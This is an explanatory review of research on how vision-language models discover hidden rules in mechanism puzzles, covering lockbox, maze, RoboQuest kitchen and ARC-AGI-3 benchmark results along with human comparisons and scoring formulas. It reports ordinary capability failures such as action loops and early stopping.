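# Open-ended search and invention by vision-language models in unfamiliar mechanism puzzles

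## What is being asked, and how it can be tested

A mechanism puzzle is a task whose solution depends on finding out, or using, how parts or rules act on one another. Examples include puzzle boxes, combination locks and many video games. Biologists and psychologists have long given such puzzles to cockatoos, raccoons, mice and people, as Zenkri and Brock recount in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026). AI researchers now give them to models that take in images and text, to learn whether a model can work out an unfamiliar mechanism and find its own solution or only rearranges solutions from its training.

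In one of the ten simulated kitchen tasks in *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a robot must open a wooden box with a tangerine inside. The lid slides sideways, but a chain of bolts holds it shut, and each bolt blocks another part until it is moved. The instructions state that a part moves only when nothing blocks it, but they don't give the order in which to move the parts. In some versions, a cover hides the places where the bolts meet, so the robot can learn what blocks what only by pulling the bolts.

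A person pulls a bolt on the covered box, and it sticks. They slide a second bolt, and now the first one moves too, which suggests that the second was pinning it. A careful person will push the second bolt back to see whether the first jams again. After a few rounds of this, they can usually guess how the remaining bolts block one another. Someone may also try something the maker never planned for, such as tipping the box so that the bolts drop clear.

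A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and replies in text, so it cannot operate a mechanism itself. Researchers therefore run it in a loop in which software shows it the scene, carries out the move it writes, and shows it the result. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, and the software around it is called a harness. The RoboQuest harness sends the model three camera images at every turn and accepts one command in reply. It keeps the whole text of the attempt but only the two latest sets of images, and it ends the attempt after 200 decisions. Such design choices can matter as much as the choice of model. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol roughly tripled its score on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions once the harness stopped discarding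 the model's earlier reasoning and the oldest part of its history.

What the person with the box builds up, bolt by bolt, is a world model. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, use the term for an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its objects, its rules and what causes what. More simply, it is the agent's own account of how things will change when it acts. They describe learning as Bayesian updating over layers of knowledge:

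P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) · P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) · … · P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)

Here e is what the agent has just observed, Ω₁ is its account of this particular box, and Ω₂ and the layers above it hold more general knowledge, such as the fact that solid objects block each other. An account becomes more credible if it predicted the observation and fits what the agent already believes about boxes in general. A simple chain of four bolts has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible release orders. The first bolt that slides must be first in the chain, which leaves six orders. General knowledge has already kept the agent from considering thousands of less plausible accounts, such as one in which the bolts respond to the time of day.

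### Three abilities under one word

"Invention" mixes at least three abilities, and there is little reason to expect a model to have them in equal measure.

Rule discovery is finding out by experiment how an unfamiliar system works and what counts as success. The games of ARC-AGI-3 require both, but the covered box requires only the first because its instructions state the goal. Construction is combining given parts into something that does a stated job, such as a vehicle made of blocks and wheels. The builder usually knows the goal and the physics, and the difficulty is that the parts can be combined in so many ways. Open-ended search has no fixed target and has to keep producing new and meaningful things, as people did on Picbreeder, a website where they bred new pictures from existing ones.

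*Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov, 2024) starts from Margaret Boden's theory of creativity. Boden called an idea creative if the person could not have had it before, given their existing way of thinking, even if somebody else had it earlier. She distinguished exploring a space of ideas, combining familiar ideas, and transforming the space by changing its rules. The paper adopts a formal version for problem solving, in which an agent has a set of concepts C, the states and actions it knows of, and a goal that it cannot reach with them. Creative problem solving is the discovery of a new set C′ = f(C), not contained in C, that lets the agent reach the goal.

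Their example is a robot that must move beans from a jar to a cooker. It knows that a spoon can hold things, but it has no spoon. It can solve the task once it adds the fact that a glass can hold things too. This standard is easy to meet, since one extra fact is enough, but it is hard to check in a VLM. We can ask a person whether they have used a glass as a scoop before, but a VLM has trained on more text and pictures than anyone could search by hand, and outsiders rarely know what was in them. The sense of "invention" that matters for these models is therefore stricter than Boden's. It requires a solution that works and that neither the task nor the training data supplied.

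Models can help to produce new things. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. But mathematics has written rules, and a proof-checking program can test every step. The open question is what models do with a mechanism whose rules nobody has stated, when they have only pictures of it and the results of their own moves.

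### What people do

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduces the Virtual Tools game, built to study how people solve physical puzzles. The player tries to get a red object into a green goal area in a two-dimensional scene of fixed and movable objects. On each attempt, the player chooses one of three oddly shaped tools and places it in the scene, after which the objects move under gravity and collide. If the red object does not reach the green area, the player resets the scene and tries again. Because each attempt allows only one placement, the player has to predict a series of collisions before placing the tool.

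The three researchers made 20 levels for the main experiment and recruited 94 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person played 14 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, participants solved 81% of their levels, from 31% on the hardest level to 100% on the easiest, and took 4.5 attempts per level. They were paid volunteers, not a random sample of people, and some may well have played the mobile physics games that inspired the design. Still, solving a new level in a handful of attempts is a demanding standard for a machine.

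Players reached solutions in very different ways. Some had the right idea almost at once and spent their remaining attempts adjusting the tool's position. Others kept trying a hopeless plan before switching to another. One participant used trial and error, insight and gradual adjustment in a single level, which the designers had built to rule out the obvious solutions. The participant apparently tried the tool as a bridge, discovered after several failures that it could hook round a ledge and fling the ball, and then needed several more attempts to get the aim right.

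Allen and colleagues also wrote a computer model of the process, which they named "Sample, Simulate, Update". It works in a cycle:

1. Sample. The program picks a movable object and considers placing a tool above or below it, so it never wastes thought on empty corners of the screen.
2. Simulate. It runs the placement four times through a physics engine with deliberately noisy collisions. The score is 1 − d/d₀, where d is the closest the red object comes to the goal, averaged over the four runs, and d₀ is the closest it would have come with no tool at all. If the score passes a threshold, the program makes the move for real. After five proposals without a good one, it takes the best so far.
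3. Update. Results, imagined and real, shift later proposals towards the places that looked promising, with an occasional fresh draw so that the program does not get stuck.

The program needed 4.24 attempts per level against 4.48 for people, and roughly the same levels were hard for both (the correlation between their solution rates was 0.86). On ten new levels with 50 new participants, and without retuning, the correlation was 0.95. Removing the sampling or the simulation made the match clearly worse in both experiments, while removing the updating did so only in the first. A rival program, which used no physics engine and had instead trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels, barely beat chance. It used a 2019 learning method, so its result has no bearing on what a modern VLM can do, but it shows that practice on similar levels is not automatically a substitute for a model of how things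 fall.

The levels where the program and people performed differently are more interesting for invention. In one hypothetical level, a tool fits a hole suspiciously well. Many people spot this quickly, but the program can only find out by simulating, and it solved the level 10% of the time. In another, the sensible plan is to work backwards from the goal and first get a ball over a barrier, and the program solved that one 8% of the time. So the program models people's trial and error well but does a poor job of modeling what they notice. It can also do better than people. In a level where the player has to tip a ball out of a container, it soon pushed a tool in from underneath, while many people kept dropping things from above.

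The Virtual Tools game is a limited test of rule discovery because it uses everyday physics, which players already understand. When Allen and colleagues let their program learn the objects' weights and frictions as it played, it fitted the human data no better, which suggests that people were not learning physics during the game.

For hidden rules, the better evidence on people comes from lockboxes, panels of sliders that block one another in a pattern the player cannot see. Zenkri, Bolenz and colleagues (2025), in *Human Exploration in Complex Problem-Solving Tasks*, had 263 people open a virtual one. The pattern stayed the same from round to round while the layout changed, so memorizing a sequence of moves did not help. According to Science of Intelligence's *When problem-solving gets physical*, a summary by the Berlin research cluster behind the study, people with an ordinary mouse clicked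 freely and often returned to states they had already tried without success. They chose moves more carefully when there was a 2.5-second delay after each one, and more carefully still when they used a device that required real pushing and pulling. A model that repeats a failed move is doing something people also do when moves take little time or effort.

### Why a right answer proves little

A model's success rate doesn't show which of three ways it used to open a puzzle box. The model may have seen the puzzle and its solution in its training data; researchers call the presence of test items or their answers there contamination. It may have tried every move until one worked. In a simple chain of four bolts, a player who tries each remaining bolt in turn needs at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pulls, even with no idea how the chain works. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and count such exhaustive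 strategies as legitimate solutions. Or the model may have understood the chain.

A model's success rate can rise without any improvement in its reasoning. Zenkri and Brock found that GPT-4o opened a simulated lockbox more often when they falsified some of the feedback on its moves, apparently because the false feedback interrupted its loops of repeated actions.

To keep models from relying on recall, Ying and colleagues propose testing them on "novel games", in which the rules, the properties of the objects or the goal are hidden from the player at the start or change during play. A new level of a familiar game does not qualify. Ordinary people must also be able to pick the game up, which rules out arbitrary designs and makes comparison with humans possible. Because a game stops being novel once models and people have experience with it, the researchers want a generator that keeps producing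 new games rather than a fixed list. They would then measure how many attempts a model needs to match an average person, look at where it explores, and question it about the rules it has inferred. They cite ARC-AGI-3, AutumnBench (grid worlds with hidden rules) and the Virtual Tools game as work in this direction.

The proposal sets out a research programme and reports no results. Several of its authors have a stake in those examples, since Allen and Tenenbaum made the Virtual Tools game and François Chollet belongs to the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3. To save labour, Ying and colleagues suggest altering the rules of popular games or having language models write new ones. A game that stays close to a famous original is easier for people to learn, but it also lets a model draw on what its training data contains about the original. They leave open the larger question of whether quick adaptation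 needs a world model at all, or whether a big enough system could adapt by generalising patterns from its training.

Experimenters rely on four checks. The first is to use unpublished items, which the model is unlikely to recall. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, come from a semi-private set of games. The second is a rules-given control, a repeat run in which the experimenter tells the model the hidden information, such as the order of the bolts, to see whether finding it was the hard part. The third is to test skills in isolation, which shows whether the model could have carried out a good plan. To do this, Liu and colleagues also put their robot directly in front of a single drawer or cube and asked for one action. The fourth is a human baseline, the results of people on the same task, which is of little use unless the experimenters state how many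 people they tested, how they chose them and what those people had seen before.

Even all four together cannot distinguish insight from luck, so someone also has to read the record of moves. For example, a player who pushes a freed bolt back in to see whether its neighbour jams again is testing an idea, since simply trying every handle gives no reason to do that.

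## Boxes with hidden locks

Zenkri and Brock kept such a record for a robot that had to open a lock. Their May 2026 study used models that were already old by then, but it shows how a model's score can rise while the model learns less about the mechanism.

The lock, called the Lockbox, is a wooden panel with four moving parts, two that slide and two that turn. Each part has only two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The box opens when the leftmost handle moves, and the player has to work out by trial which parts block which others. A robot arm with a soft hand moves the parts. Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024) built the robot for an earlier project, described in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*.

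OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, chose the robot's moves. Before each move, the arm returned to a fixed position and made a new recording of the panel. o1 then briefly described what it had observed, named one part to move and gave a short reason. Its prompt explained the aim and the layout but not how the parts interlock. Every trial started from the same position, and o1 had 20 moves to open the box.

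Zenkri and Brock varied only the input to o1. It received a colour photograph before each move in ten trials, a photograph with a depth map in ten, and an exact written list of every part's position in ten. It opened the box in eight of ten trials with each kind of input. The eight successes came within 11 moves with photographs and within 15 with the list, even though the list removes the need for vision.

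o1 was quickest with photographs, even though it often misread them. On average it misjudged the result of its own last move 21.7% of the time with photographs, 26.8% with depth maps and about 5% with the list, where its errors were reports of changes that the list contradicted. But there were only ten trials of each kind. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and the gap between 11 and 15 moves depends on when the eighth successful trial happened to finish.

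### When false feedback helps

To test whether the mistakes themselves helped, Zenkri and Brock simulated the lock in text and gave it to GPT-4o, another 2024 OpenAI model that is cheaper to run. The lock itself behaved normally, but with a set probability the program reported that a part was stuck when it had moved, or had moved when it was stuck. They tried seven probabilities between 0% and 60%, with 30 trials at each.

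With honest feedback, GPT-4o opened the box in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate peaked at about two-thirds, 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell when the share of false reports went higher.

A yes-or-no report that is false with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This limit is one bit for a reliable report, zero for a coin toss, and about 0.03 bits at p = 0.4. Oddly, then, GPT-4o did best when the reports on its moves carried almost no information about the lock.

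The false reports did reduce repetition. Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop whenever a sequence of three or more moves appeared at least twice in the same trial. With honest feedback, about 80% of trials contained a loop. With 40% false reports, the figure was about a quarter lower. Across the experiment, trials with more loops had fewer successes (a correlation of −0.69). Zenkri and Brock plausibly suggest that the model repeats itself because the description of the box stays the same when a part does not move. A false report changes the text, and the model tries something else. In a trial of 20 moves, a few such changes can be enough for success.

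The second agent succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 23% for the first, because the experimenters lied to it more often, not because it understood the lock better.

The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Loops correlate with failure, but that doesn't prove they caused it, and Zenkri and Brock say that the simulation shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't directly explain what o1 did on the real robot. They used one lock, one layout and one company's models. They also don't report a baseline that picks parts at random. If such a baseline opened this lock in two-thirds of its trials, GPT-4o's best result would be no better than chance, and its honest-feedback result would be much worse.

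For comparison, they ran a simple program that works out the dependencies by trial and error from the exact list. It opened the box every time, and its success rate had reached 80% within nine moves. Its rules come from data on 91 people who solved similar lockboxes, reported in *Extracting Principles of Exploration Strategies with a Complex Ecological Task*. But researchers who know how such locks work wrote the program, and no people opened this particular box.

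### Loops in newer models

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) tested whether the loops seen in o1 and GPT-4o persist in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two far stronger models that were among the best of late 2026. The agent sees a 2D maze from above and can turn, step forward, pick something up or toggle something. The instructions name the actions and the goal but don't explain what any object does.

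The mazes contain two kinds of barrier. A door opens if the agent holds the key of the same colour. A gate opens if the agent stands on a switch and toggles it. The switch is drawn as a circle on the floor and may be far away. Opening either barrier takes about the same work, but a key's colour suggests which door it fits, while a player can learn what the circle does only by trying it.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch, and Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes that had a switch. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up a switch 63 times, as if it were a key, and toggled the gate 66 times, as if it were a door. It never stood on a switch and toggled it. Opus 5.5 made the same two mistakes even more often.

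Both models still got stuck repeating themselves. In its failed mazes, GPT-6 Astra spent its last 30 steps on a median of seven squares, all already visited. Of the last 30 actions by Opus 5.5 before it stalled, 59% changed nothing. Its most common loop was trying to pick up a key from the next square. This works in MiniGrid, a widely used public toolkit on which the researchers built their maze, but here the agent has to stand on the key. All eight of its failures on mazes without switches ended in this loop. Opus 5.5 seems to have learned the MiniGrid rule in training and kept following it even though the pictures repeatedly showed that it did not work.

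There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The harness showed the agents only the three previous frames, which makes it hard to notice that a move failed 20 steps ago, and it presented the current state only as images. In a trial run with three weaker models, using images alone cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5 out of 45. Explaining how the mechanisms worked did not help those models, which solved 25 mazes with the explanation and 27 without it. The researchers did not run this control with the two strong models on images alone, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would get through a gate if someone explained the switch. They also tested only one unfamiliar mechanism and did not test people.

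### Ten kitchen tasks

RoboQuest, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the newest models on tasks with much more to find out. The Puzzle Box described earlier is one of its ten tasks, which all take place in a simulated kitchen and require the robot to discover hidden information. The robot has to search for objects in three tasks, inspect objects more closely in three, and run small experiments in four. In Odd Parcel, for instance, it weighs identical-looking parcels against each other on a balance, and in Wobbly Stand it puts a ball on a table to see which way it rolls and then levels the table with thin blocks.

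An attempt ends when the robot presses a red button in the kitchen, which freezes the scene. The attempt fails if even one object is misplaced or if the agent never presses the button. Six models each played the same 50 versions of every task, for a total of 500 attempts per model. All the attempts together cost about $27,000. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the two best models and of Claude Opus 5.5, which came third.

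| Task | What the agent has to find out | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Storage | where the object is, and the tokens that unlock the way to it | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| Search Room | where two or three objects are | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackout Search | the same, in the dark, with one lantern | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painted Cubes | the marks on faces it cannot see | 36 | 30 | 14 |
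| Marked Mugs | the labels under mugs or bowls that hold loose balls | 34 | 38 | 16 |
| Unfamiliar Containers | how each box opens | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Puzzle Box | the order in which the bolts come free | 90 | 96 | 68 |
| Stamp Composition | each stamp's pattern and which way round it prints | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Wobbly Stand | which legs are short, and by how much | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| Odd Parcel | which parcels weigh more or less than the rest | 10 | 10 | 8 |
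| Average of all ten | | 23.8 | 23.2 | 13.8 |
| Average without Puzzle Box | | 16.4 | 15.1 | 7.8 |

Some copies of the paper swap the labels of the last two rows, which give the averages with and without Puzzle Box. Gemini 4 Argon's ten scores add up to 238, an average of 23.8%. Without its 90 on Puzzle Box, the other nine add up to 148, an average of 16.4%. The swapped labels would mean that removing a model's highest score raises its average, which is impossible. Over all ten tasks, the other three models averaged 12.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol), 11.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) and 2.0% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

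Liu and colleagues also trained π0.5, a neural network for controlling robots, on 500 successful demonstrations of each task. When tested on kitchens and bolt arrangements that were not in the demonstrations, it still opened only one Puzzle Box out of 50 and failed at everything else.

### Bolts under a cover

Puzzle Box is by far the easiest of the ten tasks, but it contains the cleanest comparison in the study. Some versions differ from the rest only in having a cover that hides the bolts from the player. The figures below are for chains of four and five bolts.

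| Model | Success, no cover (%) | Success, covered (%) | Decisions used, no cover | Decisions used, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4 | 96.4 | 85 | 120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2 | 60.1 | 106 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4 | 36.8 | 94 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 34.6 | 107 | 175 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 almost always opened the box when they could see how it worked, but failed at about two boxes in three when they had to find out. Clumsiness can't explain the failures, because both models had already shown they could grip and slide the bolts. Liu and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times in 12 of its 26 failures on this task. This is the same loop seen in the Lockbox, in a model about two years newer. Each model played only 50 Puzzle Boxes in all, so the percentages are rough, but a drop of about 60 points in two models is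 too large to be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra did as well with the cover as without it. It may have worked out the hidden structure, but trying every remaining bolt in turn would also have been enough. That method takes at most six failed pulls on a chain of four and ten on a chain of five. If a pull takes about four commands (reach, grip, slide, let go), that comes to between 24 and 40 extra decisions, and GPT-6 Astra used 35. Its success shows that it kept track of what it had tried, which the two Claude models often failed to do, but not that it could have predicted which bolt would move next. Asking it to predict this before each pull would help to settle the question.

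Players of Puzzle Box know from the start that sliding bolts hold the lid, but in Unfamiliar Containers they don't know how the boxes open. The kitchen contains several identical closed boxes, and each has two panels with identical knobs. One panel opens the box in one of eleven ways, such as a hinged lid, a sliding lid, a drawer or a lid with a latch. The other panel is a dummy, and some boxes have only dummies. Two to four objects lie inside the boxes, and the robot has to put them all in a bowl.

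When the instruction named the opening mechanism and the robot stood right in front of one box, GPT-6 Astra opened 100% of the boxes, GPT-6.1 Sol 95% and Opus 5.5 90%. In the full task, where they had to find the mechanism themselves, GPT-6 Astra opened 70% of the boxes it tried, GPT-6.1 Sol 78% and Opus 5.5 45%, half its earlier rate. Part of that gap may come from the budget, because the single-box test allowed 50 decisions for one box and the full task allowed 200 for several boxes spread around a kitchen. GPT-6 Astra completed 3 of its 50 attempts at the whole task, which also requires finding the right boxes, getting everything out and knowing when to stop. The other two models completed none.

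### Where the attempts went wrong

The isolated tests covered eight physical skills, with 20 scenes for each and nothing to discover. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time, Opus 5.5 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol 72%. All three could nearly always drive to an object, pick it up, put it down and turn a cube over. They were worse at opening a drawer or cabinet (30% to 60%) and at sliding a thin block under a table leg (35% to 60%).

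Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra on the eight manipulation skills, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often on the full tasks. These skills therefore do not explain the gap between the two models.

Liu and colleagues then traced each failure to its source, in four steps:

1. They list everything that an attempt left undone. If two objects never reached the tray, that makes two entries.
2. For each entry, a program replays the simulation and follows the events that led to it, skipping mistakes that the agent repaired.
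3. Fixed rules assign the first unrepaired mistake to one of four causes. The agent never uncovered the information it needed (missing evidence), it had the information and acted against it or ignored it (wrong decision), it disturbed something else while acting (side effect), or it tried the right thing and fumbled it (execution failure).
4. Each failed attempt counts once, divided equally among its entries. An attempt that never found one object and dropped another counts half as missing evidence and half as an execution failure.

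Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure for all three models analysed, accounting for 39% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, 38% of Opus 5.5's and 41% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Wrong decisions caused another 25% to 34%, fumbles 19% to 23%, and side effects 7% to 13%. A person who checked 50 randomly chosen cases against the video, without seeing the program's label, agreed with the program on 46.

In almost a quarter of all failures, the object the agent needed was inside a drawer, cabinet, box or cover that the agent never opened. That hiding place had typically appeared in the agent's camera images at least five times. Places the agent never saw account for only 1% to 3% of failures.

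The models sometimes acted before they had enough information. In Odd Parcel, they put between 71% and 84% of their wrongly picked parcels into the answer box before the weighings could have shown whether those parcels were odd. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol printed about a fifth of their wrongly placed stamps without first testing them on the scratch board provided for trial prints.

The models also failed to think ahead about side effects. To read the label under a mug, the robot has to tip out the two balls inside. Every scene had an empty bowl that could have caught them, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 attempts. Only a third of the balls that came out of a mug or rolled off the wobbly stand were back in place at the end.

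### Stopping too early

Models quit in different ways. GPT-6 Astra pressed the button in 85% of its attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those presses were wrong. Opus 5.5 more often gave up, doing so in about half of its 500 attempts, typically with about 24 decisions left. No model gave up on an attempt that was already complete.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), from the same Singapore laboratory as RoboQuest, shows that models often stop even though they don't believe they are finished. In one task, an object is hidden under one of a row of cups, and before every move the model has to write down which cups are still possible. After lifting two of four cups, it might write that cups 2 and 4 remain, then name cup 4 as its answer anyway.

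Three vision-language models attempted three sets of puzzles. They were instructed to wait until only one answer was left before committing to it. When the evidence was insufficient and a model's own note still listed several answers, the model committed to one of them 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle.

The simulator can track which answers are still consistent with the evidence, so it can also grade every move. Sin and colleagues trained the models with a reward for continuing while several answers were possible and for answering once only one was. Correct answers got no extra reward, so the training did not favor lucky guesses. Afterwards the models answered on sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of attempts on the three sets, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36%. They improved by waiting longer before answering, but they did not get better at reading the evidence or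 choosing informative moves. At the same level of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before. This suggests that at least part of the problem in RoboQuest is a habit that training can change, although these puzzles were smaller and the study did not include the RoboQuest models.

The same habit appears in AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that worked on real research questions with hundreds of hours of computing time. In pilot runs they settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers barred them from writing their paper for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed too early to ideas that did not look promising.

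### Is handling really not the problem?

Liu and colleagues conclude that exploration and decisions, not handling, hold the models back. Their results allow a rough check. In the tasks with drawers and cabinets, GPT-6 Astra opened 90% of the compartments it tried and took out 79% of the objects it tried to grasp. In the isolated test, it put objects down correctly 95% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 68% for one object, 46% for two and 31% for three. If handling were the only difficulty, GPT-6 Astra should have completed roughly a third to a half of its Search Room attempts. It completed none, so something other than poor handling stopped it.

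The same check gives a different result for Opus 5.5. It needed about 26 decisions to open a compartment, not counting the drive to it, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 10. In a kitchen with eight compartments, opening them all would have taken Opus 5.5 more than its whole budget of 200 decisions. When it gave up with drawers still closed, the program recorded missing evidence, but slow handling was one reason the drawers were closed. The label doesn't show how many decisions it would have taken to get that evidence.

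*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng et al., October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a better method. A robot arm in a simulated school laboratory has to find a hidden quantity by experiment, such as the strength of an acid or the focal length of a lens. The quantity changes every time, so the agent can't recall the answer. It decides what to measure, sets up the apparatus, reads the instruments through cameras and submits a result. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7%.

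Gao and colleagues classified the models' failures and also tested what happened when parts of the task were done for them. On five of the experiments, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 20% of the time, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, never succeeded. Giving them the procedure and the formulas did not change these results. When software carried out every physical operation perfectly but left the planning and instrument reading to the model, the three success rates rose to 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. Errors in operating the apparatus were also the most common cause of failure for all seven models tested, accounting for 62% to 80% of failed runs.

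This is strong evidence because it changes only one thing. Liu and colleagues tested short skills with the information supplied, but they never ran a full task with perfect manipulation or with all the hidden information provided. The closest comparison is between the covered and uncovered Puzzle Boxes, where the missing information clearly mattered for two models.

But the two benchmarks test different kinds of discovery. EmbodiedLab uses textbook experiments. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of a titration already knows how to do one, which is probably why a written procedure didn't help. It lacks a steady grip. RoboQuest's sliding bolts have large handles that are easy to hold, and there the model lacks the procedure. The mazes with the switches support the same conclusion as the covered bolts, since they involve no physical handling and the strongest models still never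 got through a gate.

Models also still handle objects poorly in tasks with nothing hidden. RoboQuest runs in a kitchen simulator called RoboCasa365. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and a trained robot controller together completed 38.7% of the ordinary RoboCasa365 tasks tested. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that a model's robotics score depends as much on the robot's body and how the model controls it as on the model.

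So the claim that exploration is the bottleneck holds for the covered bolts and probably for GPT-6 Astra's searches, but not for robots in general. Agents that controlled the robot themselves also stopped early in EmbodiedLab. On tasks that ask for the best design, such as the strongest bridge, 80% of runs measured one design or none. Of the failed runs that the agent ended itself, half left more than a third of the budget unused. Clumsiness explains part of this, since in two-thirds of the runs the agent never measured a design of its own. But when Gao and colleagues gave four of the weaker models ready-made skills for gripping and placing, the models still gathered enough readings in only 40% to 77% of runs.

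### No people in the kitchen

Neither Zenkri and Brock nor Liu and colleagues tested people, so there is no human baseline for judging whether a success rate of 24% is poor or respectable. Most adults could presumably find two objects in a kitchen with their own hands, but the models saw three still pictures per turn, steered an arm by typing coordinates, and had 200 turns. A person under those conditions might also lose track of which drawers they had opened, or press the button too soon out of boredom.

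Liu and colleagues checked that the search tasks are possible by converting their scripted demonstrations into the same commands that the models use. Search Room took a median of 66 commands, and all 500 demonstrations stayed within the limit of 200. Blackout Search took a median of 122, and 96% of demonstrations stayed within the limit. These results don't show how well a person would do, because the scripts make no mistakes in handling drawers.

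The human lockbox experiments don't provide a comparable human baseline either. The 263 people in *Human Exploration in Complex Problem-Solving Tasks* played several rounds with their virtual lock, while o1 worked on a wooden panel and started every trial with no prior experience of it. Those people also repeated failed moves when moves had little downside. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether people with the robot's controls and the same 200 turns would pull a stuck bolt fewer times than Opus 5.5 did.

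## ARC-AGI-3, games with no stated rules or goal

Unlike the kitchen tasks, ARC-AGI-3 includes a human comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation released this collection of 135 small video games in March 2026, after paying several hundred people to play them under nearly the same conditions as the models. Nobody tells the players anything about a game, so they have to discover how it behaves and what counts as winning.

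The foundation describes the design in its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each turn, the agent receives a frame, which is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, or a short sequence of frames if its last action set something in motion. It responds with one action. The legal actions vary by game and are drawn from five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and the rest explains only the format of the reply.

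The software gives models each frame as text, as OpenAI notes, while people see a coloured grid on a screen. The text removes most of the difficulty of seeing, which in the maze experiment kept the weaker models from solving most of the mazes they could otherwise solve.

An in-house studio built the games from what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that a game was new, they asked whether one program could solve both it and an older game while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran random players through every level and aimed for fewer than one win in 10,000 tries. The opening level works as a tutorial and may be easier. For example, a random player wins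 the opening level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private games for its competition. The private games are harder and are designed to use different mechanics from the public ones, so scores on the public and semi-private sets are not comparable.

### Cards and tiles

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game, known only by the code ft09. The screen shows cards, each with coloured tiles around a symbol. The player can click anywhere, but nothing indicates which cells matter. Eventually the player clicks a tile that changes colour, and clicking it again changes it back.

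The player now knows one rule but not how to use it. The symbol in the middle of a card shows which colour each tile around it should have. When the tiles match the symbol, the level ends and a new layout appears. In a level like this, the score counts clicks made to learn how a tile behaves the same as clicks made to solve the puzzle.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten people tried the game ft09. Four finished all six levels, and two never got past the first.

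### The score

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Suppose that people typically finish a level in h actions and the agent finishes it in a actions. The report gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

On a level with a human baseline of 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 30 scores (20/30)², or 44%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the human count on a level, so 4% is also the lowest possible score for a completed level. An uncompleted level scores 0.

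ARC Prize chose the squaring so that blind search would score poorly, after a small neural network won a preview competition in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%. The network learned which actions change the screen and then tried as many of them as possible.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

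Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, needs twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth, and fails the sixth. Its weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25 = 11.25, which is divided by the total weight of 21 to give a score of 53.6%. The sixth level carries 6/21 of the weight, so the first term in the formula caps the agent's score at 15/21, or 71.4%, however fast it completes the other five. The total score is the average over all games.

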